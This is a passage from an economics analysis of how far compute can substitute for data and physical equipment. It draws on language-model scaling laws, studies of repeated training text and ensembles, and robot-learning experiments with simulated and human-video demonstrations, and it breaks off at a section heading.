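A laboratory can reach the same loss with a larger model and less text, or the reverse. One more parameter lowers the loss by αA/N^(α+1), and one more token lowers it by βB/D^(β+1). If the two exponents are equal, the ratio of these gains is (A/B) × (D/N)^(1+α). A cost-minimising laboratory makes this ratio equal to the price of a parameter relative to a token, which gives a straight line like the one economists fit to firms' choices:

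ln(D/N) = [1/(1 + α)] × ln(p_N/p_D) + constant

Its slope is σ, so σ = 1/(1 + α). Hao and Merrill (2026) derive the same result in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, along with a version for unequal exponents, in which σ always lies between 1/(1 + α) and 1/(1 + β). With exponents near 0.35, σ is about 0.74, so parameters and text are gross complements. With equal exponents, the law is a CES function with ρ = −α if output is measured on a suitable scale.

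If the model grows without limit and the text stays fixed, the parameter term disappears and the loss falls to a floor:

E + B/D^β

The table shows how far that floor is from an ordinary model's loss. It starts from Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and about 20 tokens per parameter. The last column gives the factor by which a laboratory would have to increase both parameters and text to reach the same loss.

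| Parameters, with 1.4 trillion tokens | Predicted loss | Equivalent increase in both parameters and text |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.974 | 1 |
| 700 billion | 1.929 | 2.6 times |
| 7 trillion | 1.909 | 4.5 times |
| Unlimited | 1.892 | 7.8 times |

A model with unlimited parameters trained on Chinchilla's text would therefore do as well as a balanced model with nearly eight times Chinchilla's parameters and eight times its text. Most of this reduction in text requires an enormous model.

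These figures use a later set of estimates because the original ones contained mistakes. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the software Hoffmann's team used had stopped before reaching the best fit, and that rounding in the paper made the predictions worse. The new fit raised the exponent for parameters from 0.339 to 0.348 and the exponent for data from 0.285 to 0.366. Hoffmann's team had reported a confidence interval only 0.001 wide for the exponent that governs how to divide a compute budget. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeats the reconstruction and fit on the same chart and finds a width of about 0.045.

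The main practical advice, to increase parameters and text at about the same rate, still held after both checks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that it also holds when the parameter counts contain sizeable errors. The elasticity hardly changes either. It is 0.76 with the original exponents and 0.74 with the corrected ones.

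Using estimates from newer models makes a bigger difference. Hao and Merrill list 2026 estimates for three families of language models, with exponents between 0.18 and 0.25. Averaging the two exponents within each family gives a σ of 0.81 to 0.83. With equal weights, these values raise the ceiling from about 7 times the starting level to between 20 and 29 times.

These elasticities call for caution because the formula can't produce a σ above one. More text and larger models both lower the loss, so both exponents must be positive, and 1/(1 + α) is always below one. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) remark in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* that computer scientists seem to have assumed complementarity without saying so. A good fit supports that assumption only over the range researchers have tested.

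The other is that the floor lies outside that range. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs, each with under 0.4 tokens per parameter, because their losses were up to 70 per cent higher than those of runs with similar compute. The 7-trillion-parameter model in the table would have only 0.2 tokens per parameter. If the excluded runs are a guide, it would do worse than the formula predicts.

### Why compute is different from model size

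The elasticity of 0.74 applies to parameters and text, but the question for a growth model is about compute and text. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for every token:

C ≈ 6ND

Training compute includes the calculations needed to process the data, so a laboratory that doubles its training text and keeps the same compute budget has to halve the size of its model.

Replacing N in the scaling law with C/(6D) gives the elasticity between compute and data. Call the parameter term of the loss P and the text term T, and let both exponents equal α. As long as text is scarce enough for T to exceed P:

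σ = 1 / [1 + α + 2αP/(T − P)]

This is always lower than 1/(1 + α). With α at 0.357, the average of the corrected exponents, the upper limit on the elasticity between compute and data is therefore 0.74 if a model is trained on each token only once. The elasticity σ is 0.70 when the parameter term is a tenth of the text term, 0.48 when it is half, and zero when the two are equal. At that last point, the laboratory has divided its compute optimally and wouldn't use more text even if it were free. The floor is the same as before, because with fixed text the only way to use more compute is to enlarge the model.

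Laboratories can also train on the same text more than once. One pass through all of the text is called an epoch, and training for R epochs takes about 6NDR calculations. Because repetition increases compute without adding text or enlarging the model, it is a more direct test of whether compute can replace data.

Li and colleagues have some evidence from images, which are closer than text to what a robot's camera records. They adapted an existing vision model to new classification tasks in 80 settings, varying the number of images, the model's size and the difficulty of the task, and tracked the loss during training. For tasks with 500 categories, their fitted exponents imply a σ of 0.66 to 0.69 between images and training steps. For tasks with two categories, the range is 0.72 to 0.98, partly because extra images hardly lower the loss. The elasticity therefore depends on the task, so a single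 figure for "data" could be misleading.

### What repeated text is worth

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated text with fresh text. They trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs. At each size, they also trained models for a single epoch on different amounts of fresh text to work out how much fresh text would have brought the same improvement as repetition.

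In a second epoch, a repeated token was worth nearly as much as a fresh one (0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens). The value fell quickly after that. For models with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, the average repeated token was worth half a fresh one after four or five epochs. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten epochs.

The best use of a fixed text was to increase the model's size and the number of epochs together, but only up to a point. With 500 million tokens, the lowest predicted loss came from a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs. With a billion tokens it came from 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs. Doubling the text thus raised the amount of compute worth using nearly fourfold, from about 2.6 × 10^18 calculations to 10^19. Beyond these amounts, more compute made the models worse, because they began to memorise their text instead of learning general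 patterns from it. (A laboratory can always leave chips idle, so in a production function output would level off at this point instead of falling.)

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, also find a limit to the value of repetition, which they express as a multiple of the original text. In their formula, the amount of fresh text that repetition can replace approaches this limit as the number of epochs grows. At 20 tokens per parameter, their estimates imply that endless repetition makes a text as useful as one about 20 times longer for a model with 14 million parameters, but only about 5 times longer for one with 600 million. If that trend continues, repetition will be a poor substitute for fresh text in much larger models.

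They also tried paraphrasing, using a small language model to rewrite each document up to 16 times, for instance as a list of questions or a table. This worked better than repetition for models below about 50 million parameters and worse for models above about 190 million. The result may partly depend on the paraphrasing model, since a better one could add more variety. But a better model would also bring in knowledge from its own training data, so the gain wouldn't come from compute alone.

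Chai and Xiong find that repeated tokens become more valuable when there is more text per parameter, while Qin and colleagues find the opposite. Chai and Xiong point out that Qin and colleagues' formula can't represent harmful repetition, yet about a quarter of their own repeated runs that had a suitable comparison ended up worse than a single pass over the same text. Chai and Xiong's method is more direct, so their answer is probably more reliable for small models. Both studies imply a limit to how much repetition can help.

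### Unlimited compute with 200 million tokens

Chai and Xiong used the same training recipe for every model. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how much a laboratory could gain by choosing a recipe suited to scarce text and unlimited compute. They used only 200 million tokens of web text, a tiny amount by current standards, which allowed them to train models with far too many parameters for that much text.

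With the usual methods, more epochs and more parameters both eventually raised the loss. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Kim and colleagues then adjusted the weight decay, which discourages memorising by pulling parameters towards zero during training. After this change, larger models always did better, though the largest needed about 30 times the standard weight decay.

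They also trained several models on the same text, each with a different random starting point and reading order, and averaged their predictions. Such a group, called an ensemble, helps because each model picks up somewhat different patterns. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each already performed better than the predicted limit for a single model of any size.

| Recipe, with 200 million tokens | Lowest loss | Text the standard recipe would need | The same for the best models they trained |
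|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1 times | 1 times |
| Stronger weight decay, unlimited parameters | 3.43 | 2.29 times | 2.09 times |
| Ensembles of unlimited number and size | 3.17 | 5.17 times | 3.75 times |

The 5.17-fold saving in training data is an extrapolation to infinite compute. An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models achieved a 3.75-fold saving without extrapolation, so most of the saving is achievable with finite compute.

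The loss still has a floor, at 3.17. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and estimated that, with infinite text, the loss would fall to between 1.89 and 1.96. On their 200 million tokens, the best recipe with infinite compute therefore closes only about a third of the gap between the standard recipe and infinite text. With better training, the benefit of larger models also runs out sooner. Under the stronger weight decay, doubling a model's size cuts its distance from the floor by about half, compared with about a fifth under the 2022 law. At 1.4 billion parameters, a single model is already within 0.04 of its floor.

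An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, which would matter for a robot that has to react quickly. But Kim and colleagues found that they could train one small model on text written by an ensemble of eight, mixed with the original text, and keep 83 per cent of the improvement. They could even use text from a single model to train a better one of the same size. Neither procedure adds any information about the world, so these gains come purely from using more compute on the same text.

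The saving in data was larger when an existing model received extra training in mathematics. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text scored 40.6 per cent on three tests, while the ordinary procedure scored 39.2 per cent with 73 billion. But the existing model had already been trained on a great deal of other text, so this saving applies only to specialised data. A robot firm might be in a similar position if it could start from a model that could already predict how objects behave.

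Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) followed this up in October with experiments on 100 million tokens, in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*. They worked out how settings such as weight decay should change with the amount of text, the model's size and the number of epochs, and how to divide a compute budget between larger models, more epochs and more ensemble members. The earlier recipe they compared against reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10^19 calculations and got worse with more compute. Theirs reached 3.27 with the same compute and less than 3.20 with ten times as much.

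So with a good training recipe, more compute keeps helping where Chai and Xiong's models had begun to deteriorate. But an ordinary single pass over 100 million tokens, at 20 tokens per parameter, takes about 3 × 10^15 calculations, and Baron and colleagues' largest compute budget was about 33,000 times that.

Their formula for the loss also limits the gain from ensembles. For a given model size, text and number of epochs, the gain from M members is a fixed maximum multiplied by (1 − 1/M)^μ. If μ is one, as their statistical argument suggests, two members give half the maximum gain, five give 80 per cent and ten give 90 per cent.

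### How better algorithms move the ceiling

Better training methods raise the ceiling set by a fixed text, much as better software raises the one set by a fixed number of robots. If an algorithm makes every token as useful as m tokens were before, the floor becomes:

E + B/(mD)^β

A higher m lowers the floor, just as more text would, but the floor stays above E as long as m and D are finite. The elasticity doesn't change, because both exponents stay the same. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, m is 5.17. Their estimates for larger datasets suggest that m is about the same at every size, although they have tested this only up to 1.6 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth of Chinchilla's training data.

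Whether a factor of 5.17 is large depends on whether it is compared with growth in the supply of text or in laboratories' need for it. Kim and colleagues report that the amount of web text grows by about 3 per cent a year, while the compute that laboratories use for this kind of training grows fourfold. At 3 per cent a year, the supply of text would take about 56 years to match the gain from the new methods. But a laboratory that wants to increase its models and its text at the same rate needs twice as much text whenever its compute grows fourfold, so the same gain would meet its needs for about two and a half years before it needed another improvement of the same kind.

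Algorithms would have to make text nearly twice as useful every year to keep it from becoming the bottleneck. With existing algorithms, more compute would only bring models closer to the limit set by the available text.

### A growth model that borrows its exponent from scaling laws

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, use scaling laws to choose the elasticity in a model of the AI industry. Their AI firms add to a stock of general ability, and the amount they add depends on compute and data:

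F = Z × [aC^ρ + (1 − a)D^ρ]^(γ/ρ)

Z is the firm's technology. The paper sets ρ to −0.2, which makes the elasticity of substitution, σ, about 0.83. It sets γ to 1.3, so doubling both compute and data more than doubles the addition to Z. The paper justifies the negative ρ with a scaling law in which compute and data have the same exponent.

The 2022 law uses parameters where Zhang and Zhang use compute. An elasticity of 0.83 is reasonable for parameters and data, and in line with the recent model families that Hao and Merrill list, but it is too high for compute and data, at least when models read each token once. Even with an exponent of 0.2, the earlier formula gives σ = 0.63 when the parameter term is half the text term, and a lower value near the best division of compute between parameters and text. Repeating text or building ensembles would allow compute to grow without new data, but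 the laws that describe those methods have extra terms and don't imply a constant elasticity.

Zhang and Zhang also attribute the floor to "irreducible entropy", the part of text that nobody could predict, but only E fits that description. The rest of the floor, B/D^β, comes from having too little data and was large in Kim and colleagues' experiment. This matters for growth because a firm can reduce that part by collecting more data or finding better algorithms.

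Their results depend heavily on σ. With equal weights and fixed data, unlimited compute could raise a firm's additions to its AI ability about 91-fold at a σ of 0.83, but only about 13-fold at 0.74. Hao and Merrill start from the same scaling law and simplify it to a σ of zero, where extra compute adds nothing once data run short. They consider this a reasonable approximation, and it may be for a firm deciding how large a model to train next year. But a long-run growth model needs to measure how far compute can substitute for data, and a σ of zero rules out that substitution.

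These ceilings also depend on γ, which describes how valuable a lower loss is. Zhang and Zhang set it above one because they think models become much more useful when they cross certain thresholds, such as being able to write code. The scaling law determines how easily one input replaces another at a given loss, but it can't confirm how much a lower loss is worth, which remains a judgment.

### What firms did when data became more expensive

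Economists have also estimated the elasticity from the behaviour of ordinary firms. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026) uses records from a large cloud-computing provider from 2015 to 2021. The records show how many gigabytes each of tens of thousands of firms stored each month, the hours of processor time it used and what it paid.

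The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), came into force in May 2018. It made data more expensive to keep, because firms had to protect personal information better, record how they used it and delete it on request. Demirer and colleagues compared firms operating only in the EU with similar firms operating only in the United States. Two years after the law took effect, the European firms stored 26 per cent less data than the American ones and used 15 per cent less computation.

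The European firms cut back on both data and computation, though they cut data by more. If computation were a good substitute for data, they might have used more computation.

Demirer and colleagues estimated σ with the price-response method, fitting a CES function to the way firms changed their mix of data and computation when cloud prices changed. Like Raval, they isolated price differences that had outside causes, in their case by predicting each firm's prices from changes that affected many firms at once. Their estimates range from 0.32 in manufacturing to 0.44 in software. Using these elasticities, they calculated that an average increase of 22 per cent in the cost of data would explain the firms' response to the privacy law.

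On average, the European firms' ratio of data to computation fell by about 12 per cent relative to the American firms' while the cost of data rose by 22 per cent, which on its own would suggest a σ of roughly 0.64. The published estimates are more reliable, because a formula that holds for each firm need not hold for averages across firms, but they too are well below one.

Computation makes up 77 per cent of these firms' spending on data and computation. If computation became free and unlimited while their data stayed fixed, their output of processed information would double at a σ of 0.32 and rise 3.2-fold at 0.44, according to the formula that Jones and Tonetti apply to free software. Both ceilings are lower than those implied by the scaling laws.

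The results are similar when Demirer and colleagues leave out firms that use several cloud providers, or look only at start-ups, which seldom have their own computers. But they exclude multinational companies, which are the most likely to train large AI models.

The study is useful for modelling robots mainly because it observes how firms respond to actual prices. It shows that firms in many industries, including manufacturing, don't readily substitute computation for data when data become more expensive, at least within a couple of years. The cloud provider's storage charges also provide a market price for data that a firm collects itself, which usually has none.

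But storing a recording costs much less than making one. A grocery firm can keep a video of a robot packing eggs for very little, while producing the video requires a robot, eggs and often a person to operate the arm. A firm might respond quite differently to an increase in the cost of making recordings than to an increase in the cost of storing them.

The data in the study also serve a different purpose from training data. Much of what a business stores is records such as orders, customer accounts and backups, and it uses processor time to look them up and update them. If it deletes a customer's account, it no longer needs the computation that went with it, and extra processing can't bring the account back, so data and computation naturally rise and fall together. A firm training a robot, by contrast, wants it to learn general skills from recordings, and can train it on each recording repeatedly,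 as language models are trained on repeated text. The low elasticities for cloud storage therefore don't rule out much easier substitution in training. Gigabytes also don't measure quality, and firms facing the privacy law presumably deleted their least useful files first.

A better estimate for robots would need purchase prices for training data, which are starting to appear. In *The Economics of AI Training Data*, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026) document 78 data acquisitions by AI developers, with prices such as one to four dollars a minute for video. They find that most transactions remain private and that nobody has yet measured how the elasticity between compute and data varies across kinds of task.

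## Can simulation and human video replace data from real robots?

A robot firm with plenty of chips can generate data continuously by running a simulator. Engineers know the laws of mechanics well enough to calculate roughly what happens when a gripper pushes a box, so the simulator adds information that the firm's own recordings don't contain. A language-model laboratory that runs out of text can only train again on what it has or rewrite it.

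Using video of people doing a task replaces recordings that need a robot with recordings that need only a person and a camera, which helps if robots are the scarce input. It doesn't replace data with compute, because the video is also real-world data.

### How compute becomes robot data

Engineers make training data with a physics simulator by building a virtual robot and workspace, calculating forces and movements in small time steps, and generating the images the robot's cameras would see. A planning program can then solve the task thousands of times. Engineers can also start from a few human demonstrations and vary them. MimicGen does this by cutting each demonstration into segments, such as reaching for a cup and lifting it, shifting the segments to suit new object positions, and rejoining them. In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a version of MimicGen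 to turn 10 demonstrations of a task into 1,000.

Simulators still need measurements from the real world. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) replayed a real arm's recorded movement in their simulator and adjusted the virtual joints until the hand stayed within about 2 centimetres of the recorded path. Some materials are hard to simulate however carefully engineers measure them. Maddukuri and colleagues name liquids and soft objects as examples, and the robot in their pouring task pours a ping-pong ball instead of a liquid.

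A learned world model might help with those materials. It is a neural network trained on video to predict the next frames, and some versions also use the robot's actions as input. Nobody has to write down the mechanics of a wet sponge, but the model can learn how a sponge behaves only from recordings of sponges, and the video it generates can look convincing but show the wrong physical result.

Shi and colleagues tested a more limited use of such models. They used a video model to turn 50 real demonstrations into 1,000 altered ones that looked different but contained the same movements. A robot trained on both sets placed objects in a bowl in 67 per cent of trials, compared with 72 per cent for a robot trained on the originals alone. With 64 trials each, the difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the altered videos helped.

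Human video has the opposite problem, since the scenes are real but a hand isn't a gripper. Researchers can describe both the hand and the gripper by the movement of the wrist and the positions of the fingertips. When they train on human video, they leave the robot's joint commands blank, so the robot has to learn those commands from another source.

### Adding simulated demonstrations

Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining Of Diffusion Policies For Planar Pushing*, varied the amounts of real and simulated data separately. Their camera-guided robot arm pushes a T-shaped block across a table to a target position. They trained it on 10, 50 or 150 real demonstrations, alone or with 500 or 2,000 simulated ones, and tested each version 20 times.

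With 10 real demonstrations, the robot succeeded twice without simulated data and 14 times with the best mixture of real and simulated data. With 50, the best mixture raised the number of successes from 10 to 19. With 150, the robot succeeded every time without simulated data, so adding it could not raise the success rate.

To run more trials, they repeated the experiment with a second simulator in place of the real world and up to 4,000 demonstrations from the first simulator. Success rose with the amount of data from the first simulator and then levelled off. The plateau was higher when there were more demonstrations from the second simulator.

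They also found a likely reason for the plateau. In one run on the real robot, most of the robot's actions resembled those in the real demonstrations, even though the training set contained ten times as many simulated ones. The robot appeared to rely on simulated data mainly in situations that the real data didn't cover, so adding more would help little once those gaps were filled.

More accurate physics improved the robot's performance when adding data no longer did. With the same number of demonstrations, the robot's success was 15.5 per cent better when the two simulators used the same physics. Matching the images as well helped further, but matching only the images slightly hurt, because the robot could no longer tell which simulator's physics applied. Engineers can therefore raise the plateau by using compute for more accurate simulation, provided they know what to simulate.

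Maddukuri and colleagues found diminishing returns from simulated demonstrations in a kitchen task, moving objects from a counter to a sink. The success rate was 44 per cent with 50 real demonstrations alone, 53 per cent with 500 simulated ones added and 67 per cent with 10,000 added. On average, each of the last 9,500 simulated demonstrations raised the success rate by about a twelfth as much as each of the first 500.

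Too much simulated data can also lower a robot's success rate. A humanoid robot trained on a task with 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations succeeded most often, 95 per cent of the time, when 99 per cent of the examples it saw during training came from simulation. At higher shares, its success rate fell to as low as 60 per cent, slightly below the 65 per cent it achieved with real data alone. A firm can avoid this by limiting the simulated share.

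### How many simulated demonstrations replace a real one?

One way to find an exchange rate between simulated and real data is to compare two robots that succeed about equally often, one trained with simulation and the other with more real data. Wei and colleagues' results allow two such comparisons. Two more come from *HyperSim*, in which Dong, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to move objects out of a deep bin, using 10, 20 or 35 real demonstrations with or without 400 simulated ones.

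| Study | With simulation | Real data only | Simulated demonstrations per real one replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 10 real, 14 successes in 20 | 50 real, 10 in 20 | 50 or fewer |
| Wei and colleagues | 50 real, 19 in 20 | 150 real, 20 in 20 | about 20 |
| Dong and colleagues | 10 real, 11 in 20 | 20 real, 9 in 20 | 40 or fewer |
| Dong and colleagues | 20 real, 13 in 20 | 35 real, 14 in 20 | about 27 |

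The table assumes that Wei and colleagues' best mixtures used all 2,000 simulated demonstrations, the most they used in any real-robot test. In both studies, it seems to take more simulated demonstrations to replace a real one when fewer real ones remain.

These are averages over all the simulated data, and the last simulated demonstrations are worth less than the first. For the value of one more, Wei and colleagues provide a formula. In the experiment with two simulators, the robot's prediction error on new examples was roughly proportional to:

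S^(−0.332) × D^(−0.397)

S is the number of simulated demonstrations and D the number from the stand-in real world. Replacing one real demonstration without changing the error takes about (0.397/0.332) × S/D, or 1.2 × S/D, extra simulated ones. With 2,000 simulated demonstrations, that is 16 when there are 150 real ones, 48 when there are 50 and 239 when there are only 10. Cutting the real demonstrations from 50 to 10 would take about 13,700 simulated ones in total, more than three times the largest number tested.

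The rate also depends on how performance is measured. Wei and colleagues fitted a second formula to the errors in the robot's chosen movements. Under that formula, each real demonstration is worth about 1.7 times as many simulated ones as under the first.

None of these results gives an elasticity of substitution (σ). Wei and colleagues' formula is a Cobb-Douglas function, which assumes that σ is one. Estimating σ would require several data mixtures that perform equally well, and both grids are too coarse for that. Dong and colleagues included only one amount of simulated data in their grid, and Wei and colleagues tested two on the real robot.

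Twenty trials are also too few to compare success rates reliably. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, tested the same trained robots repeatedly and found that two sets of ten trials differed by two successes on average, which is as large as some of the differences in the table. Dong and colleagues' robot, for example, succeeded in 70 per cent of trials when trained on simulation alone but in only 55 per cent after they added 10 real demonstrations. Chance may explain much of this drop, though a poor mixture of simulated and real data could also be responsible.

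A CES function may not fit, whatever the value of σ. When σ is one or less, output is zero if either input is missing, but Wei and colleagues' robot worked perfectly without simulated data. When σ is above one, adding more of either input can raise output without limit, but the gains from adding simulated data levelled off.

The multiplier m, which the last section used for algorithms that make each token more useful, fits better. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, simulation made 10 real demonstrations at least as useful as 50, and 50 about as useful as 150, so m was about 5 with 10 real demonstrations and about 3 with 50. A firm that increased its real demonstrations fivefold, from 10 to 50, would have raised its effective data only threefold.

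If m keeps falling this way, simulation helps a firm early on but matters less as real data accumulate. How soon that happens depends on the task. Wei and colleagues needed only 150 demonstrations for pushing, but they note that robots often still make mistakes on other tasks after thousands. In Maddukuri and colleagues' hardest test, which involved several tasks and unfamiliar objects, simulation still helped when there were 400 real demonstrations.

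### Practising in simulation

All these robots learned by imitating simulated demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, a robot tries the task itself and a program rewards it for succeeding, so it can find movements that no demonstration contains. Shi and colleagues combined the two methods. They first trained a robot on 20 to 50 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning in simulation, while continuing to train it on the real demonstrations so that it didn't forget them.

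They started from π0.5, a large robot model that its developer, Physical Intelligence, had trained on recordings from many robots. Its average success rate over four tabletop tasks was 27 per cent with real demonstrations alone, 46 per cent with simulated ones added and 66 per cent after practice.

Better simulated data alone did not explain the gain. In a drawer-opening task, the researchers recorded a robot that had become skilled through practice and trained another to imitate it, using about as much simulated experience as the full method. The imitator opened the drawer in 20 per cent of trials, compared with 65 per cent for the robot that practised for itself. The robot that practised used 20 real demonstrations and also did better than one trained on 200 real demonstrations without simulation.

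Shi and colleagues report how long each step took, so the drawer task gives a direct exchange rate between compute and real data. Practice in simulation took 9.4 hours on two H100 chips, or about 19 chip-hours, and replaced at least 180 demonstrations, which is about six minutes of chip time per demonstration. Collecting 200 real demonstrations took about two working days, or roughly five minutes each. If a chip costs $3 an hour and an operator $30, replacing a demonstration costs about 31 cents, compared with $2.40 to collect one. Building the simulator took another working day, which adds $1.33 per demonstration replaced if it is used for one task, or 33 cents if four tasks share it, as they did in this study.

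The saving disappears without real demonstrations to start from. When Shi and colleagues removed real data from both stages of training, success at placing objects in a bowl fell from 81 to 6 per cent. Practice also helped less when the task required precision. When the robot had to fit a 2-centimetre peg into a hole only a quarter of a centimetre wider, practice raised success from 32.5 to 42.5 per cent, with 50 real and 500 simulated demonstrations.

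### Recordings of people

Simulation provides movements that a robot can make, but in artificial scenes, while human video shows real scenes but human hands instead of the robot's. In *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation*, Fang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether each could make up for what the other lacks. For each of four two-armed tasks, such as stacking bowls, they collected 500 demonstrations in simulation, 500 by people and 80 by the real robot. They trained on the simulated and human demonstrations together, then on the real robot's demonstrations, and tested the robot in places with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting and objects.

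| Training data | Success in familiar scenes | Success in unfamiliar scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Robot only | 40% | 9% |
| Robot and human | 42.5% | 22.5% |
| Robot and simulation | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| All three | 67.5% | 62.5% |

In unfamiliar scenes, human data alone added about 14 points to the success rate and simulation alone about 19, but together they added 54. Success rates don't rise in proportion to skill, so this comparison may exaggerate how much the two sources help each other. But it suggests that the mix of data matters as well as the amount, which a growth model with a single stock of data leaves out.

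Follow-up tests support the explanation that robots learn different things from simulation and human video. When Fang and colleagues removed the human recordings with varied backgrounds, success at stacking bowls on unfamiliar surfaces fell from 80 to 20 per cent. Simulation helped mainly when the bowls were in positions that neither the people nor the robot had demonstrated.

For stacking bowls in unfamiliar scenes, 8 robot demonstrations with both other sources worked as well as 160 without them. That puts m at about 20, well above the values for simulated demonstrations alone, but the estimate comes from a single task with 20 trials per point.

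People also recorded demonstrations about five times as fast as an operator controlling the robot did. Fang and colleagues compared two ways of spending eight hours of recording time, adding 400 simulated demonstrations to each. The success rate was 35 percentage points higher with 80 robot and 400 human demonstrations than with 160 robot demonstrations. In terms of the growth models, people and cameras substituted for half of the robot time.

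Unlike ordinary home videos, these showed people performing the same tasks as the robot, filmed from the height of the robot's head, while a headset tracked their hands. When Fang and colleagues left out the hand tracking and trained only on the images, the robot's success rate at stacking bowls fell from 75 to 40 per cent.

A firm could instead use compute to search existing video for useful clips, rather than to make new recordings. *SiMDex* (Lin, Ohkawa and colleagues, 2026) started with 829 hours of video of people handling objects, with their hand movements already tracked. For each robot demonstration, a program looked for clips with similar instructions and hand positions, then ranked them by how closely the movements matched. It kept less than 5 per cent of the collection.

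A two-handed robot trained on the selected clips scored 62 per cent on three tasks, with partial credit for unfinished tasks, compared with 48 per cent for one trained on randomly chosen clips. The selection helped with twisting a wheel and picking up objects, but not with using a drill, because the videos showed no drilling.

Lin and colleagues repeated the test with four amounts of robot data, from 3.1 to 24.9 hours. As robot data fell from 24.9 to 6.2 hours, the score with selected clips stayed between 57 and 59 per cent, while the score with random clips fell from 51 to 41 per cent. At 6.2 hours, using selected rather than random clips added 17 percentage points, more than the 10 points gained by keeping random clips and quadrupling the robot data.

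That probably overstates how much robot data the clips can replace. The program chose the clips using 12.4 hours of robot demonstrations, so the robots trained on less data still benefited indirectly from the rest. The largest set also included older, lower-quality recordings, and each score comes from only five trials per task.

### When simulation alone is enough

Robots can learn to walk without any recordings of real walking. In 2022 Nikita Rudin and colleagues trained a four-legged robot in minutes by simulating thousands of copies at once, and the learned behavior worked on the real robot. Walking suits simulation because engineers know the robot's body precisely and can vary the slope and friction of the virtual ground enough to cover real conditions. The robot can also rely largely on its joint and balance sensors, so the simulator doesn't need realistic images.

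Handling objects is harder because the robot has to see them and control how they move when it touches them. When Shi and colleagues trained π0.5 in simulation with widely varied textures and no real demonstrations of the task, it placed objects in a bowl in only 11 per cent of trials. But they also cite work from 2026 in which manipulation skills transferred directly to real robots after larger and more varied training in simulation, so such low success rates are not a general limit on what simulation can achieve.

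Dong and colleagues got much further with simulation alone. They scanned the robot's workplace with cameras and a laser to make the simulated background realistic, and moved objects during the simulated demonstrations so that the robot had to correct itself. π0, a large robot model and the predecessor of π0.5, succeeded in 75 per cent of trials within three attempts without real demonstrations of the task. A small model without π0's earlier training succeeded in 25 per cent. With 35 real demonstrations, π0 reached 95 per cent and the small model 80 per cent.

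The difference between the models matters for the growth question because π0 had already learned from many recordings of other robots doing other tasks. This is partly why it needed no real data on this task.

Cowling compared how well π0.5 and a small model could put a green ball in a basket using a cheap arm, without training either in simulation. After 12 demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded in 16 of 40 trials and the small model in 1. After 100, the small model succeeded in 37 of 40, while π0.5's success rate had stayed near 70 per cent since 25 demonstrations. Cowling kept the length of training fixed, so π0.5 might have improved further with longer training. In these trials, π0.5's earlier training on data from other robots helped most when demonstrations on the arm were scarcest, as simulation did for Wei and colleagues when real data were scarcest.

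A grocery firm that buys such a model can start packing after collecting a few dozen recordings of its own. It needs so few because others have already operated robots for many hours. Those hours still count towards D for the economy as a whole.

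## Can digital inputs replace physical equipment?

The firms in the last section used computation to reduce the number of recordings they needed, but they still needed robots. Economists have no standard estimate of how far compute can replace robots or other equipment, so modellers borrow estimates for other pairs of inputs, usually capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti use the capital-labour estimates to justify a σ of 0.3 between tasks, and Trammell and Korinek cite them as a reason to start with models in which σ is below one.

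### Borrowing from capital and labour

In 2022 Sebastian Gechert and colleagues combined published estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in a meta-analysis. After correcting for publication bias, which arises when journals prefer some results to others, they found an average of about 0.3. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimate the elasticity at between 0.5 and 0.7. They build on Raval's comparison of US factories and add the effect of production moving between factories when wages change. Young (2025), whom Jones and Tonetti also cite, finds about 0.4 to 0.5 using a nested CES production function with capital, labour and the goods and services that firms buy from one another.

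These estimates are lower than some economists used to assume. Nordhaus (2017) reviewed earlier work in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* and could not reliably distinguish the elasticity for the whole US economy from one. Even within the newer range, the effect on output varies widely. With equal weights, unlimited amounts of one input raise output by 35 per cent at a σ of 0.3 and fivefold at 0.7.

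The larger problem is that software and robots are both capital, so a study of capital and labour measures how easily firms replace people with software and robots together. That can be very different from how easily they replace robots with software.

Suppose a robot with the right software packs as many boxes as a person does. Warehouses can then replace people with robots one for one, so σ between capital and labour would be very high. But σ between the robot and its software is zero, because neither can pack boxes without the other.

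Software can also substitute for machines when capital and labour are strong complements. A warehouse might need one supervisor per aisle however many machines it has, which would make capital and labour strong complements, but better routing software could still let half as many forklifts move the same pallets. In a nested CES function, the outer elasticity is between capital and labour, and the inner elasticity, between software and machines, can take any value.

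### Estimates for information technology

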